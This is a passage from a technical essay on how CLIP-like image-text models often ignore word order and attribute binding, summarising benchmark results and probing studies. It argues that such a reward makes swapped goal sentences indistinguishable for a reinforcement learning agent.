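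Benchmarks of swapped captions often mix possible scenes with absurd ones. *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) presents more than 50,000 test cases made from real photographs, many by exchanging two objects or attributes in a description. "The dog behind the tree" becomes "the tree behind the dog", which is a possible scene. But the paper's examples also include "the grass is eating the horse" and "the open cat and the crouched door". A model that chooses one of these captions has made a real error, but its error rate on the benchmark isn't the rate at which an agent would get a wrong reward, because an agent can't produce most of the absurd scenes.

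The verdicts for an exactly order-blind reward are as follows:

| Kind of goal | Example | Swapped version | Do the words settle the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of an object | a banana | none | Yes |
| Pose of a single body | a humanoid robot kneeling | same pose | Yes |
| Attribute of the only object | a red cube | same object | Yes |
| Joint presence | a cube, a ball and a mug | same scene | Yes, but a plain sum gives partial credit |
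| Symmetric relation | a cube next to a ball | same scene | Yes |
| Attribute binding | a red cube and a blue ball | a blue cube and a red ball | No |
| Asymmetric relation | the left bowl on the right bowl | the right bowl on the left bowl | No |
| Who does what to whom | the red robot pushes the blue robot | the blue robot pushes the red robot | No |
| Number bound to kind | two cubes and three balls | three cubes and two balls | No |
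| Order of steps | wipe the table, then water the plant | water the plant, then wipe the table | No |
| What a "not" applies to | the cube is on the table and the ball is not | the ball is on the table and the cube is not | No |
| Impossible swapped version | the robot opens the door | the door opens the robot | Yes, in practice |
| Odd but possible swapped version | a cup on a saucer | a saucer on a cup | Only if the designer wants the usual scene |

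### How often word order decides who did what

If nearly all sentences had an absurd swapped version, the rows marked "No" would matter little. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) measured how often people can do without word order in simple sentences with a subject, a verb and an object (*Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*).

They took such clauses from real text and reduced each to three words: the verb and the two main nouns. They removed word endings that would give the answer away and showed the nouns in random order. Participants had to pick the noun that performs the action. The instructions gave the example "chewed bone dog", where the answer is the dog. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

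Average accuracy was between 88% and 90% in four English versions of the experiment, with 329 analyzed sets of answers, and 87% in a Russian version with 79 participants. Russian marks the roles mainly by word endings and has a much freer word order than English, so the similar accuracy suggests that the result isn't specific to English.

Mahowald and colleagues then gave a similar task to a small neural network. It received a vector for each of the three words and had to predict which noun was the subject. Across 30 languages from eight families, the median accuracy was 87%, ranging from 65% for a Chinese collection of texts to 99% for a Hungarian one. This experiment was less controlled than the human one because the words kept their endings, which can show which noun is the subject. Accuracy averaged 89% for languages that mark the roles with case endings and 82% for the others.

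Mahowald and colleagues conclude that grammatical cues are necessary in at most 10–15% of such clauses. This estimate excludes clauses with pronouns, which made up about 85% of the original English sample. Forms such as "I" and "me" often reveal the roles by themselves. When clauses with pronouns are included, word order is redundant in about 95% of English clauses. Participants also saw no surrounding text, which would have helped them.

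Participants made the fewest errors when a living thing acted on a lifeless one, as in "guys cooked food", and the most when a lifeless subject had a living object, as in "shops have owners". Clauses with two living things were also hard, since "Petrarch meets Laura" is as plausible as "Laura meets Petrarch". In about 5% of the English items, the word meanings misled most participants into choosing the wrong noun, and a reward that relied on those meanings would favour the wrong scene.

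### From sentences to tasks

These results suggest that if a household robot's goals resemble the events people usually write about, word meanings will often be enough to tell who does what without word order. However, the 87–90% figure may not apply to rewards in general, for several reasons.

The experiments covered only the roles of subject and object, so nobody had to decide which of two blocks was red or which of two steps came first. Mahowald and colleagues caution that their figures don't measure the redundancy of grammar as a whole, and that longer sentences contain more relationships to work out. Knowledge of the world helps people match colors to objects when the phrase is "a black jacket and a blue sky", because skies are often blue, but not when it is "a red cube and a blue ball".

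A reversible clause in ordinary text typically involves two people, but on a robot's table two lifeless objects are often just as interchangeable. Either bowl can go on the other, and either block can go on the left. Assembly tasks have similar pairs, such as a long bolt for the left hole and a short bolt for the right one. Experimenters often choose interchangeable blocks on purpose, because they allow many tasks with little equipment.

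People describing a scene rarely need word order to rule out an odd event, because odd events rarely happen. But an agent learning to produce a scene tries many arrangements, including ones no photographer would come across, and repeats those that earn a high reward. A scene's rarity in ordinary life is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent will find it. A designer may also want an unusual scene because it won't come about by itself.

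Mahowald and colleagues explain why language has strict word order even though it is usually redundant. They imagine a language that puts the subject first 70% of the time and the object first 30% of the time. A speaker of this language who says "man bit dog" will probably be misunderstood, because dogs bite men far more often than men bite dogs. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that 99 out of 100 such events are dogs biting men. The probability that the speaker means a man biting a dog is then

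(0.01 × 0.7) / (0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 0.02.

Even if the subject came first 99% of the time, the probability would be only one half. Weak information about word order therefore helps least with unusual goals, where it matters most. The same problem arises with a reward that responds weakly to word order, because the unusual goal scores higher only if Δ is larger than the bias towards the usual scene.

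Apparently no one has measured how many real robot instructions are reversible. Wanna and colleagues counted negations, conditions, repeated actions and multi-step commands, but not reversible instructions, though their examples include clear cases such as "Put the cloth to the left of the spoon". Counting verbs wouldn't give the number either, because the same verb can appear in both reversible and irreversible instructions. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) reports that "move" and "put" account for 65% of the episodes in BridgeData V2, a large collection of robot demonstrations. One of its examples, "Put the corn into the pot", uses the same verb as the cloth instruction but becomes absurd when the corn and the pot are swapped.

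*RT-1* (2022) describes a robot controller trained on 130,000 demonstrations, and its list of skills allows a rough estimate of how often swapping the objects in an instruction matters, for one set of 744 instructions. About a fifth of them involve a single object, such as picking up a can or knocking it over. Another third move an object into or out of a container, and most of these can't be swapped, since a bowl won't fit into a bag of chips. The largest group, 337 instructions or 45%, asks the robot to move one object near another. Because "near" is symmetric, swapping the two objects doesn't change the final scene. Few of the 744 instructions therefore have a harmful swapped version if only the final scene counts, but nearly half do if it also matters which object the robot moves.

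## How closely image-text models fit the description, and why

Real image-text models respond to word order at least a little. The strength and direction of this response determine how far the results for a reward that ignores word order entirely apply to them.

### Swapped captions for photographs

In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured the effect on a large scale with ARO (attribution, relation and order), a benchmark of swapped captions. They started from Visual Genome, which has more than 100,000 photographs labeled with objects, attributes and relations. They looked for two different objects that each took up at least a quarter of the picture's width and height, and cropped the photograph to those two. They then used a template to generate the correct and swapped captions. They left out symmetric relations such as "near", and ended up with 23,937 cases for relations and 28,748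 for attributes.

In each case, the model scores both captions against the photograph, and the answer is right if the correct caption scores higher. Guessing would be right half the time. CLIP did only a little better than that:

| Model | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62% | 59% |
| BLIP | 88% | 59% |
| X-VLM | 87% | 73% |
| Flava | 73% | 24% |

The other three are image-text models from the same period. One of them, BLIP, learned partly from machine-written captions. It scored 88%, so even in 2022 some models could often match attributes to the right objects.

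The figures for relations are averages over 48 kinds of relation, weighted equally. "To the left of" and "to the right of" make up nearly two-thirds of the cases. CLIP was right in 49% of those cases, and no other model did better than 52%. An average over all cases would therefore be closer to 50% for CLIP and BLIP than their figures in the table.

Flava's scores respond to word order, but mostly in the wrong direction. It scored the swapped caption higher in 98% of the cases with "riding". A model that ignored word order would give both captions the same score, so Flava's 24% is not evidence that it ignores word order.

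ARO also holds the picture fixed and compares two captions, while an agent's training holds the caption fixed and compares scenes. Suppose a model scores "the horse is eating the grass" above "the grass is eating the horse" for every picture because the first sentence is more usual. It gets the ARO case right without using the picture, but this preference is useless as a reward because it adds the same amount to every scene. Results for a version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues retrained on swapped captions suggest that this happens. The retrained model reached 100% on "eating" and 99% on "wearing", where the swapped caption is usually absurd, but stayed at 50% on left and right, where both captions are plausible.

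Another test paired each photograph with its original caption and four scrambled versions, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. CLIP picked the original in 46% of cases on one collection of photographs and 59% on another. BLIP did so in only 32% and 37%, despite its much better results on attributes. CLIP's scores therefore depend somewhat on word order. But nobody would give an agent a scrambled caption such as "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene" as a goal, and a model can detect that the caption is odd without identifying which object is green.

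### Two coloured objects

Koishigarina and colleagues removed plausibility as a clue by using computer-generated scenes of two objects, in which the swapped caption is as plausible as the correct one. Their first set, CLEVR, has cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. The second, PUG:SPAR, has pairs of animals with unusual colours or textures, but blue animals are always on the left and red ones on the right. They built a third set, PUG:SPARE, to break this link between colour and position, with 12 kinds of animal and 8 colours in every combination.

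CLIP chose the correct caption over the swapped one in 56% of cases on CLEVR, 51% on PUG:SPAR and 50% on PUG:SPARE. Plausibility couldn't help it choose in these tests, and its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Later models of the same type do not necessarily do better. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them, including SigLIP, which differs from CLIP mainly in its training loss. The first column below shows results on CLEVR-bind, where each scene has two objects and each caption describes one object, such as "purple sphere". The last column shows results on What'sUp, which tests spatial relations with four captions per picture.

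| Model | CLEVR-bind | ARO attributes | What'sUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (B/32) | 22.2% | 61.3% | 31.9% |
| CLIP (B/16) | 20.2% | 61.8% | 30.5% |
| CoCa | 19.2% | 50.8% | 24.5% |
| BLIP | 11.1% | 59.4% | 24.4% |
| SigLIP | 13.3% | 48.4% | 26.0% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 25% |

SigLIP did worse than CLIP in all three tests. BLIP's 59.4% on ARO attributes is far below the 88% in the 2022 results. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a version of BLIP trained further on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and the two groups may also have computed the scores differently. So a model's name is not enough to predict how well its scores reflect binding.

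The test itself may partly explain the results below 25% on CLEVR-bind. Koishigarina and colleagues object to captions that mention only one of the two objects. For a picture of a yellow sphere and a red cube, "yellow cube" is wrong, but it combines the color of one object with the shape of the other, and CLIP learned to prefer captions that cover the whole picture.

### Credit for the best overall matching

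Each Winoground example has two pictures and two captions, which avoids the problem of a model preferring one sentence regardless of the picture. Besides the image score, Winoground has a text score, which requires the model to rate the right caption higher for each picture, and a group score, which requires the model to pass both the image and text tests.

The more lenient matching test of Zhu and colleagues from October 2025, called GroupMatch, only requires Δ > 0. The image score requires Δ to be larger than |L|, where L is the sum of scene B's leads over scene A under the two sentences. To express the text score in the same way, let M be the sum of sentence b's leads over sentence a on the two scenes:

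M = [R(A, b) − R(A, a)] + [R(B, b) − R(B, a)].

Sentence a then scores (Δ − M)/2 higher than sentence b on scene A, and sentence b scores (Δ + M)/2 higher than sentence a on scene B. The text score therefore requires Δ > |M|, and the group score also requires Δ > |L|. With random scores, Δ, L and M are equally likely to be the largest in absolute value, and Δ is positive half the time, so the chance of meeting the group score's requirements is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Zhu and colleagues derive the same value from a general formula.

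The table shows their results on Winoground and on ColorSwap, a benchmark of swapped colours with the same two-by-two form:

| Model | Winoground: group score | GroupMatch | ColorSwap: group score | GroupMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25% | 60.00% | 12.00% | 77.67% |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25% | 67.00% | 30.33% | 88.00% |
| SigLIP-L16 | 13.00% | 69.50% | 37.00% | 91.33% |
| SmolVLM-256M | 7.25% | 61.75% | 30.00% | 80.00% |
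| GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | 91.38% | 91.08% | 97.42% |
| Random scores | 16.67% | 50.00% | 16.67% | 50.00% |

If CLIP ignored word order except for random noise, Δ would be positive in about half of the ColorSwap examples. It is positive in 78%, so the scores contain information about the binding. For SigLIP-L16, Δ is positive in 91% of the examples, but 54% of all the examples have a positive Δ and still fail the group score. In these examples, the binding shifts the scores in the right direction, but a general bias towards one picture or one caption outweighs the shift.

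Such leans also explain how CLIP can score swapped captions differently and still be right only 50% of the time on the coloured animals. If |M| is larger than |Δ|, the same caption scores higher on both pictures, so CLIP is right on one and wrong on the other. Accuracy can therefore be 50% even if Δ is usually positive.

GroupMatch is too lenient for judging a reward, and the group score is stricter than necessary. The group score penalises a model for favouring one caption over another, which does no harm when the agent trains on a single caption. Zhu and colleagues note that the two measures coincide when a group has one picture and several captions. An agent's reward involves the reverse, one caption and several scenes.

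Grouping also makes GroupMatch easier to pass. When Zhu and colleagues removed the groups from Winoground and had SigLIP-B16 match all the pictures to all the captions at once, only 44% of the matches were correct.

GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model from April 2025, clearly doesn't fit the bag-of-words description. Its score for a picture and a caption comes from the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the caption describes. It passes the group score on 91% of ColorSwap examples, and newer models probably do at least as well. But scoring this way isn't enough to ensure a good result, since SmolVLM-256M, a much smaller model that also answers yes or no, does only about as well as SigLIP-B16.

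### Training rarely requires word order

CLIP is trained to pick an image's caption out of a large batch, where most of the other captions are about something else. It can nearly always do this from the words alone, without using their order. For a picture of a dog on a beach, the words "dog" and "beach" are enough to tell the right caption from thousands about cars, weddings and soup.

An invented example shows how little a model would gain by learning word order. Suppose that for a given picture, one caption in ten million is the swapped version of the right one. A batch of 32,768 captions then contains a swapped version about 0.3% of the time. CLIP's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is −ln p for each picture, where p is the probability the model gives to the right caption. A model that ignores word order but is otherwise perfect would give each of the two captions a probability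 of one half in those batches, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and would have zero loss in the rest. Learning word order would reduce its average loss by only about 0.002.

To test whether the task really requires so little, Yuksekgonul and colleagues destroyed the order and measured what was left. They used COCO's test set of 5,000 photographs, and had the models find a matching caption for each photograph among all the captions in the set. They then repeated this with shuffled captions, and separately with photographs cut into pieces and reassembled at random. The table shows how often the top-ranked caption was right:

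| Shuffled | CLIP | BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.3% | 81.4% |
| Nouns and adjectives in the captions | 42.0% | 71.0% |
| All words in the captions | 34.1% | 69.0% |
| Four vertical strips of each photograph | 41.0% | 70.5% |
| Nine patches of each photograph | 28.4% | 59.4% |

CLIP lost about a third of its correct answers when all the words were shuffled and more than two-fifths when the image patches were. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the losses marginal, which understates CLIP's. Still, picking captions at random would succeed only about once in 5,000 attempts, so CLIP keeps most of its ability to find the right caption when word order is removed. Part of the loss may also come from scrambled sentences and pictures looking unlike anything in CLIP's training data.

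Further training on the same kind of task doesn't help much either. As a control for another experiment, Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on COCO without adding any swapped captions. Its top-ranked caption was then correct 59% of the time, up from 50%. But its accuracy on ARO's attributes rose only from 62% to 65%, and it picked the original caption over the scrambled ones in 36% of cases, down from 46%.

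### How Δ can vanish

The training task explains why a model has little reason to learn word order. It doesn't show where the binding gets lost, and on this point there are two competing accounts. A short formula helps to compare them. If we scale all vectors to length 1, the cosine is just the product v · w, and the interaction contrast becomes

Δ = ( f_I(A) − f_I(B) ) · ( f_T(a) − f_T(b) ).

Multiplying out the brackets gives back the four scores. The first bracket is the difference between the image vectors of the two scenes, and the second is the difference between the text vectors of the two sentences. Δ is zero if the two scenes have the same image vector or the two sentences have the same text vector. It is also zero if both differences are nonzero but at right angles. In that case each encoder records the binding, but in a direction that doesn't show up when the image and text vectors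 are compared.

All three effects can be present to some degree. Suppose the image vectors of scenes A and B have a cosine of 0.98, as do the text vectors of sentences a and b. The difference between the vectors in each pair then has a length of √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2, so Δ can be at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the cosine between the two differences is 0.2, Δ is only 0.008.

### A proof that swapped scenes share a vector

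Kang and colleagues argue that the image difference must be zero in any model that compares single vectors by their angle, however well it is trained. They start from four conditions that an ideal model should meet. A picture of a cube and a ball should score higher with "cube" than with the name of an object that isn't in it. Two pictures of the same object in different colours should be more similar to each other than either is to a picture of another object. A picture of a red cube should be closer to "red" than a picture of a blue cube is. A picture of a red cube and a blue ball should have a different vector from a picture of a blue cube and a red ball. They derive that the last condition cannot hold if the others do.

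The derivation starts with a picture of two objects, x and y. It should be similar to pictures of x and of y alone, and dissimilar to pictures of all other objects. Kang and colleagues therefore look for the unit vector v that maximizes

v · i(x) + v · i(y) − (the sum of v · i(z) over all other objects z),

where i(x) is the image vector of object x. This equals v · (2i(x) + 2i(y) − S), where S is the sum of the vectors of all the objects, x and y included. They take S to be about zero, on the grounds that random vectors in a space with many dimensions are spread evenly in all directions. The best v then points in the direction of i(x) + i(y), so the vector of a two-object picture is the sum of the two objects' vectors, scaled to length 1.

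Next comes colour. Since an object should stay recognizable in any colour, a colour can shift its vector only slightly. Since the shift should also bring the picture closer to the colour's name, they let it point towards t(a), the text vector of colour a:

i(x in colour a) = (1 − δ) i(x) + p t(a),

with a small δ. The requirement that the vector has length 1 fixes p through the equation p² + 2(1 − δ) p cos θ = 2δ − δ², where θ is the angle between i(x) and t(a). With δ = 0.1 and cos θ = 0.2, for instance, p is about 0.29. The object appears in this equation only through the angle θ. If the cube and the ball are at the same angle to "red", red shifts both by the same amount. The same holds for blue, with an amount q.

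Adding up the two coloured objects now gives

red cube + blue ball = (1 − δ)( i(cube) + i(ball) ) + p t(red) + q t(blue),

and the blue cube and the red ball add up to exactly the same thing. Scenes A and B have the same vector, which contradicts the last condition.

This is an elaborate version of an encoder that adds one vector for each shape and one for each colour. It depends on several assumptions:

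| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| A two-object picture has the vector that maximizes the expression above | The vector can have an extra component that records the binding |
| The vectors of all objects add up to about zero | The sums contain another term, but it is the same for both scenes, so the result still holds |
| A colour shifts every object in the direction of the colour's name | The shift can depend on the object, and the two totals can differ |
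| Both objects are at the same angle to each colour's name, and δ is the same throughout | Red can count for more on the cube than on the ball, and the totals can differ |

The last assumption is reasonable for the proof, because a single pair of objects for which a model loses the binding is enough to show that the model isn't ideal. Kang and colleagues suggest a car and a ball in red and black. The first assumption is the weakest, because the condition only requires a picture to score higher with the objects it contains than with others, and many vectors besides the maximizing one satisfy it.

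A small invented example shows how much room this leaves. Let the vectors have six entries, for cube, ball, mug, red, blue and binding:

| Picture or word | Vector |
|---|---|
| Scene A (red cube, blue ball) | (1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Scene B (blue cube, red ball) | (1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| "cube" | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| "mug" | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |

Both scenes have a cosine of 0.60 with "cube" and 0 with "mug", as they should. A picture of a red cube alone can have the vector (1, 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0) and one of a blue cube alone (1, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0). These two pictures have a cosine of 0.8 with each other and 0 with a picture of a plain ball, and only the red cube is close to "red". All the conditions on objects and colours listed above hold, but scenes A and B have different vectors, with a cosine of 0.82. If sentences a and b have the same vectors as the scenes they describe, the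 reward is right for both goals. The conditions as stated are therefore compatible, at least for a few objects and colours.

Kang and colleagues simulated shifts that don't point exactly towards the colour's name by adding random vectors to them, and found that the cosine between the swapped scenes stayed close to 1. But the condition fails only if the cosine is exactly 1, and two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.99 are 0.14 apart. A trained encoder's deviations also may not be random.

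The proof is more convincing as a description of a tendency. A model that mainly has to recognize the parts of a picture does well by adding their vectors, but the sum loses the binding. Measurements on real CLIP vectors are consistent with this. If a picture's vector is the sum of k object vectors at right angles to each other, its cosine with each of them is 1/√k, so it should fall as k grows. Kang and colleagues found that the more labelled objects a photograph contains, the lower its similarity to each object's name. Beyond six to eight objects, the similarity was no higher than that between object names and pictures of random noise.

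### Reading the binding from each encoder

If the proof described CLIP exactly, no method could tell from a picture's vector whether the cube or the ball was red. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this with linear probes. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. For each shape, they trained one probe to name its colour from CLIP's image vector and another to name it from the text vector. The test scenes contained combinations of coloured objects that hadn't occurred in training.

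On CLEVR, the probes named the right colour in 96% of the pictures and practically 100% of the captions. On PUG:SPARE, the results were 95% and 100%. Koishigarina and colleagues compare this with the 12% expected from guessing among eight colours. The results are also far above a fairer baseline, a probe reading a vector that records which colours are present but not where. On CLEVR, that probe would be right in 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 ≈ 56% of cases, because both objects have the same colour one time in eight and it would otherwise have to guess between two.

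They also trained encoders from scratch to report only which colours were present. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for pictures and 85% for captions. The caption figure is high for a supposed bag of words. This training gave the encoders no reason to keep the binding, but didn't force them to discard it.

In another experiment, the task was to detect whether a picture full of green spheres and red cubes also contained a single red sphere. The other objects already include both red and spheres, so only the combination of color and shape distinguishes the red sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the picture. Comparing the same pictures with captions that did or didn't mention a red sphere was no better than guessing.

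So the information is in both vectors, but the cosine doesn't use it. To find out why, Koishigarina and colleagues looked at the probes' weights and found that the probes for pictures and for captions relied on quite different directions, with a cosine of 0.20 between their weights on CLEVR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE. In the six-entry example, suppose the text encoder stores the binding in a seventh entry, which is always 0 for pictures, and leaves the sixth at 0. Both encoders then distinguish the two bindings perfectly, but the difference between the two picture vectors is at right angles to the difference between the two caption vectors. All four cosines are 0.91, so Δ is zero.

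Each CLIP encoder uses many internal vectors, one for each patch of the picture or piece of the text, but passes on only one of them for the comparison. The probes were applied to the vectors that remain after this last step, a form of pooling, so their success with two objects shows that most of the binding information survives it. With more objects, their accuracy falls from about 90% to about 60% on pictures but stays above 80% on captions. Some of the information about crowded pictures is evidently missing from the final vector, though these results don't show whether it is lost during pooling or earlier. Kang and colleagues got better scores than CLIP's by keeping all the internal vectors, but they also trained a small network to interpret them, so the improvement may not come only from skipping pooling.

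### Turning the text vectors

If the image and text vectors store the binding in different directions, turning one set so that the directions line up should be enough. Koishigarina and colleagues did this with a method they call LABCLIP, which multiplies the text vector by a matrix W before the comparison, so that the score becomes f_I(image) · W f_T(sentence). They trained W on correct and swapped captions and left CLIP itself unchanged. W has about 590,000 entries, compared with CLIP's 428 million parameters.

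Accuracy at choosing the correct caption over the swapped one rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR's test scenes and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. The cosine similarity between the two sets of probe weights on CLEVR rose from 0.20 to 0.75.

This result contradicts one of the conclusions that Kang and colleagues draw from their proof, namely that re-projecting CLIP's vectors cannot cure the flaw. With the matrix, and leaving aside any rescaling, the interaction contrast is

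( f_I(A) − f_I(B) ) · W ( f_T(a) − f_T(b) ).

If scenes A and B had the same image vector, this would be zero for every W, and no matrix could choose the right caption for both. The same would be true if the two sentences had the same text vector. Since the matrix does succeed, real CLIP vectors must violate the equality in the proof, at least for simple scenes with two objects. The binding may still have little influence on CLIP's ordinary scores, which use no such matrix.

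To support their view, Kang and colleagues also trained CLIP further on computer-generated scenes, and separately trained a small network to score pairs of CLIP vectors. Both scored about 25% on What'sUp, which is near chance. Koishigarina and colleagues raised accuracy on What'sUp from 31% to 54% by training their matrix on spatial relations. The training data may explain the difference. Koishigarina and colleagues trained on one half of the benchmark and tested on the other, whereas Kang and colleagues trained on generated scenes and tested on photographs. A failure to carry over from one kind of picture to another isn't evidence that the information is missing from the vectors.

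The experiments with the matrix also support the explanation based on the training task. Koishigarina and colleagues trained another version of the matrix without adding swapped captions. It did just as well on CLEVR, probably because CLEVR has so few combinations of shapes and colours that swapped captions turn up in the same batch anyway. This rarely happens with ordinary captions from COCO, and training on those raised accuracy on ARO's attributes only from 63% to 64%. With swapped captions added, accuracy reached 69%.

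That 69% is far below the results on generated scenes, so the binding is much harder to recover from photographs with this method. The method does even worse on new combinations of colour and shape. In the CLEVR results, every shape had appeared in every colour during training, though not in the same pairs. On another dataset, where some coloured shapes, such as brown cubes, never appeared in training, the matrix was right in only 1.29% of cases, and CLIP with all its parameters retrained was right in 0.25%. The matrix seems to learn how CLIP stores particular combinations rather than a general rule for binding any colour to any shape.

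The matrix also lowers accuracy on simpler tasks. On ImageNet, where the model has to name the main object in a photograph, accuracy fell from 56% to 46% with a matrix trained on COCO captions, and to 51% with one trained on captions from a larger web collection. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off between recognizing single objects and binding attributes to them. This would fit the weaker reading of the proof by Kang and colleagues, that a space well arranged for recognizing parts leaves less room for how they are combined. But the loss was only half as large with the web captions, so a good part of the loss with COCO captions probably comes from the choice of training captions.

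## What the agent learns when several goals earn the same reward

Text-side invariance makes two different goals the same learning problem. Which table the agent produces then depends on the work each one takes, the agent's habits before training, or luck, rather than on the designer's sentence. The derivations and numbers here are original unless a source is named.

### One learning problem for two goals

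Suppose a designer trains one agent on a goal sentence g and a second agent on its swapped version g′. Both agents start from the same network, learn with the same algorithm and act in the same environment, and neither of them reads the sentence. The expected return of a policy π is

J(π, g) = E[ R(s₁, g) + γ R(s₂, g) + γ² R(s₃, g) + … ],

where s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on are the states the policy reaches, and the discount γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sentence affects only the scores, not the states that a given policy reaches, and text-side invariance makes the scores for g and g′ equal. The two sums therefore agree term by term:

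J(π, g) = J(π, g′) for every policy π.

Every policy earns the same return for g as for g′, so the two goals have the same optimal policies. If a training run for g and one for g′ use the same random numbers, they have the same actions, images, rewards and network weights throughout, whether or not the algorithm ever finds an optimal policy.

This limits the agent's average success rate over the two goals to one half, and a better algorithm or longer training can't raise that limit. Let P_A be the probability that the trained agent ends with scene A (the red cube and the blue ball), and P_B the probability that it ends with scene B (the blue cube and the red ball). Both scenes can't be on the table at once, so P_A + P_B is at most 1. The agent behaves the same way whichever sentence the designer typed, so its success rates for the two goals are P_A and P_B, and their average is at most one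 half.

The result also holds approximately when word order slightly affects the reward. If swapping the words changes each score by at most ε, it changes the return of a T-step episode by at most Tε. A policy that is optimal for g′ then falls short of the best return for g by at most 2Tε. With ten steps and ε = 0.004, a policy that is optimal for the wrong sentence falls short of the best return for the right one by at most 0.08.

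### An agent that reads its instruction

Many robot controllers take the sentence as an input, so that one network can follow many instructions. Such an agent can respond differently to sentence a, which describes scene A, and sentence b, which describes scene B. Whether it learns to depends on the rewards. The table below lists its four possible responses for two cases. In the first, scene A scores 0.31 and scene B scores 0.30 under both sentences. In the second, both scenes score 0.30.

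| Response to a | Response to b | Average reward if A scores higher | Average reward if the scenes tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.310 | 0.300 |
| A | B | 0.305 | 0.300 |
| B | A | 0.305 | 0.300 |
| B | B | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The second row, the intended behaviour, earns exactly as much as the third, in which the agent gets both instructions wrong. When the two scenes score the same, the reward doesn't favour responding to the two sentences differently or in the same way. When scene A scores higher, the agent earns most by producing scene A every time, so training discourages it from acting on the difference between the sentences, even if it understood both beforehand.

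### Which goals fit the reward

A similar ambiguity arises in reward learning, where an algorithm infers a reward function from evidence of what people want, such as demonstrations or comparisons between two behaviours. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) analyses how much such evidence can reveal. Often several reward functions fit the evidence equally well, even with unlimited data, so the reward function is only partially identifiable.

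They describe a data source as a function d, where d(R) is the data that would result if R were the true reward function. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if d(R₁) = d(R₂). This grouping is the data source's invariance partition, where an invariance is a change to the reward function that doesn't change the data. The partition shows how ambiguous the source is. With unlimited data, a learner can find the right group, but it can't determine from the data which member of the group is the true reward function.

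The best-known example is potential shaping. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from a state s to a state s′, where Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Over an endless run, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₁), where s₁ is the starting state, and this term is the same for every policy. Shaping therefore changes the individual rewards but not the ranking of policies, so demonstrations by a perfect expert can't reveal it.

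Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the learned reward is for. Let u(R) be whatever the designer wants to compute from it, such as the set of optimal policies. The ambiguity is harmless for this use if

d(R₁) = d(R₂) implies u(R₁) = u(R₂).

Potential shaping passes this test when the designer only wants an optimal policy, but not when she wants to know how much each move is worth.

Skalse and colleagues find that most data sources are informative enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. Comparisons that reveal only which of two behaviours is better are an exception. For example, three outcomes worth 0, 1 and 10 have the same order as three worth 0, 9 and 10, but an even chance of the best or the worst outcome is better than getting the middle one for certain only in the first case.

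Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can also be harmful in another. Suppose a push tips a block to the left or to the right with equal probability. Many data sources reveal only the average reward for the push, so a learned reward might give 1 for left and 0 for right, or the reverse. In an environment where the push always tips the block to the left, the first reward gives the push 1 and the second gives it 0. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that depend on where an action leads.

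Skalse and colleagues ask which reward functions fit the data. With a bag-of-words reward, the designer already has the reward function, and the open question is which goals fit it. The goal sentence determines the reward function, and the agent learns its policy from that function. Skalse and colleagues show that anything computed from an object is unaffected by changes that leave the object the same. Since g and g′ give the same reward function, they have the same optimal policies and the same estimated value for each state.

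Their test for harmlessness also applies here. Suppose the designer wants the cube and the ball in different colours only so that a camera can tell them apart. Sentences a and b then serve her equally well, so it doesn't matter that they share a reward. But the ambiguity is harmful if a customer has ordered the red cube.

A reward-learning algorithm has to choose one of the reward functions that fit the data, and its designers can decide how it chooses. A reinforcement learning agent, by contrast, has no step at which it compares the possible goals. It learns whatever behaviour training strengthens, and an observer can only work out afterwards which goal that behaviour serves.

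### The arrangement that takes less work

If scenes A and B have the same score, discounting favours the one the agent can reach sooner. Suppose the agent receives a single reward of 1 for completing either scene, γ is 0.99, and scene A takes 20 steps while scene B takes 10. Completing A is then worth 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818 and completing B is worth 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, so the optimal policy produces scene B for either sentence.

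A similarity reward, which gives every image a score, has the same effect. Suppose scenes A and B score 0.29 and all other tables score 0.24. Over an endless run, an agent that reaches its scene after 10 steps and stays there has a return of about 28.5, compared with 28.1 if it takes 20 steps. To make up for the ten-step delay, the slower scene would have to score 0.0553 more than the other tables instead of 0.05, an increase of about 0.005.

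Which scene takes less work depends on where the agent starts. If the table already shows scene B, the best policy is to leave it alone. If some episodes start closer to scene A and others closer to scene B, the best policy is to produce whichever is closer. An agent with this second policy follows neither sentence, and its behaviour fits the unstated goal of making the colours differ with as little work as possible.

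Physical differences between objects can also affect which goal the agent learns. If a robot arm can lift a small bowl faster than a large one, it can learn to put the small bowl on the large one whichever order the words are in. The difference in speed doesn't matter if the episode has a fixed length that allows enough time for either scene, and the agent receives an undiscounted reward only at the end.

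### What the agent tended to do before training

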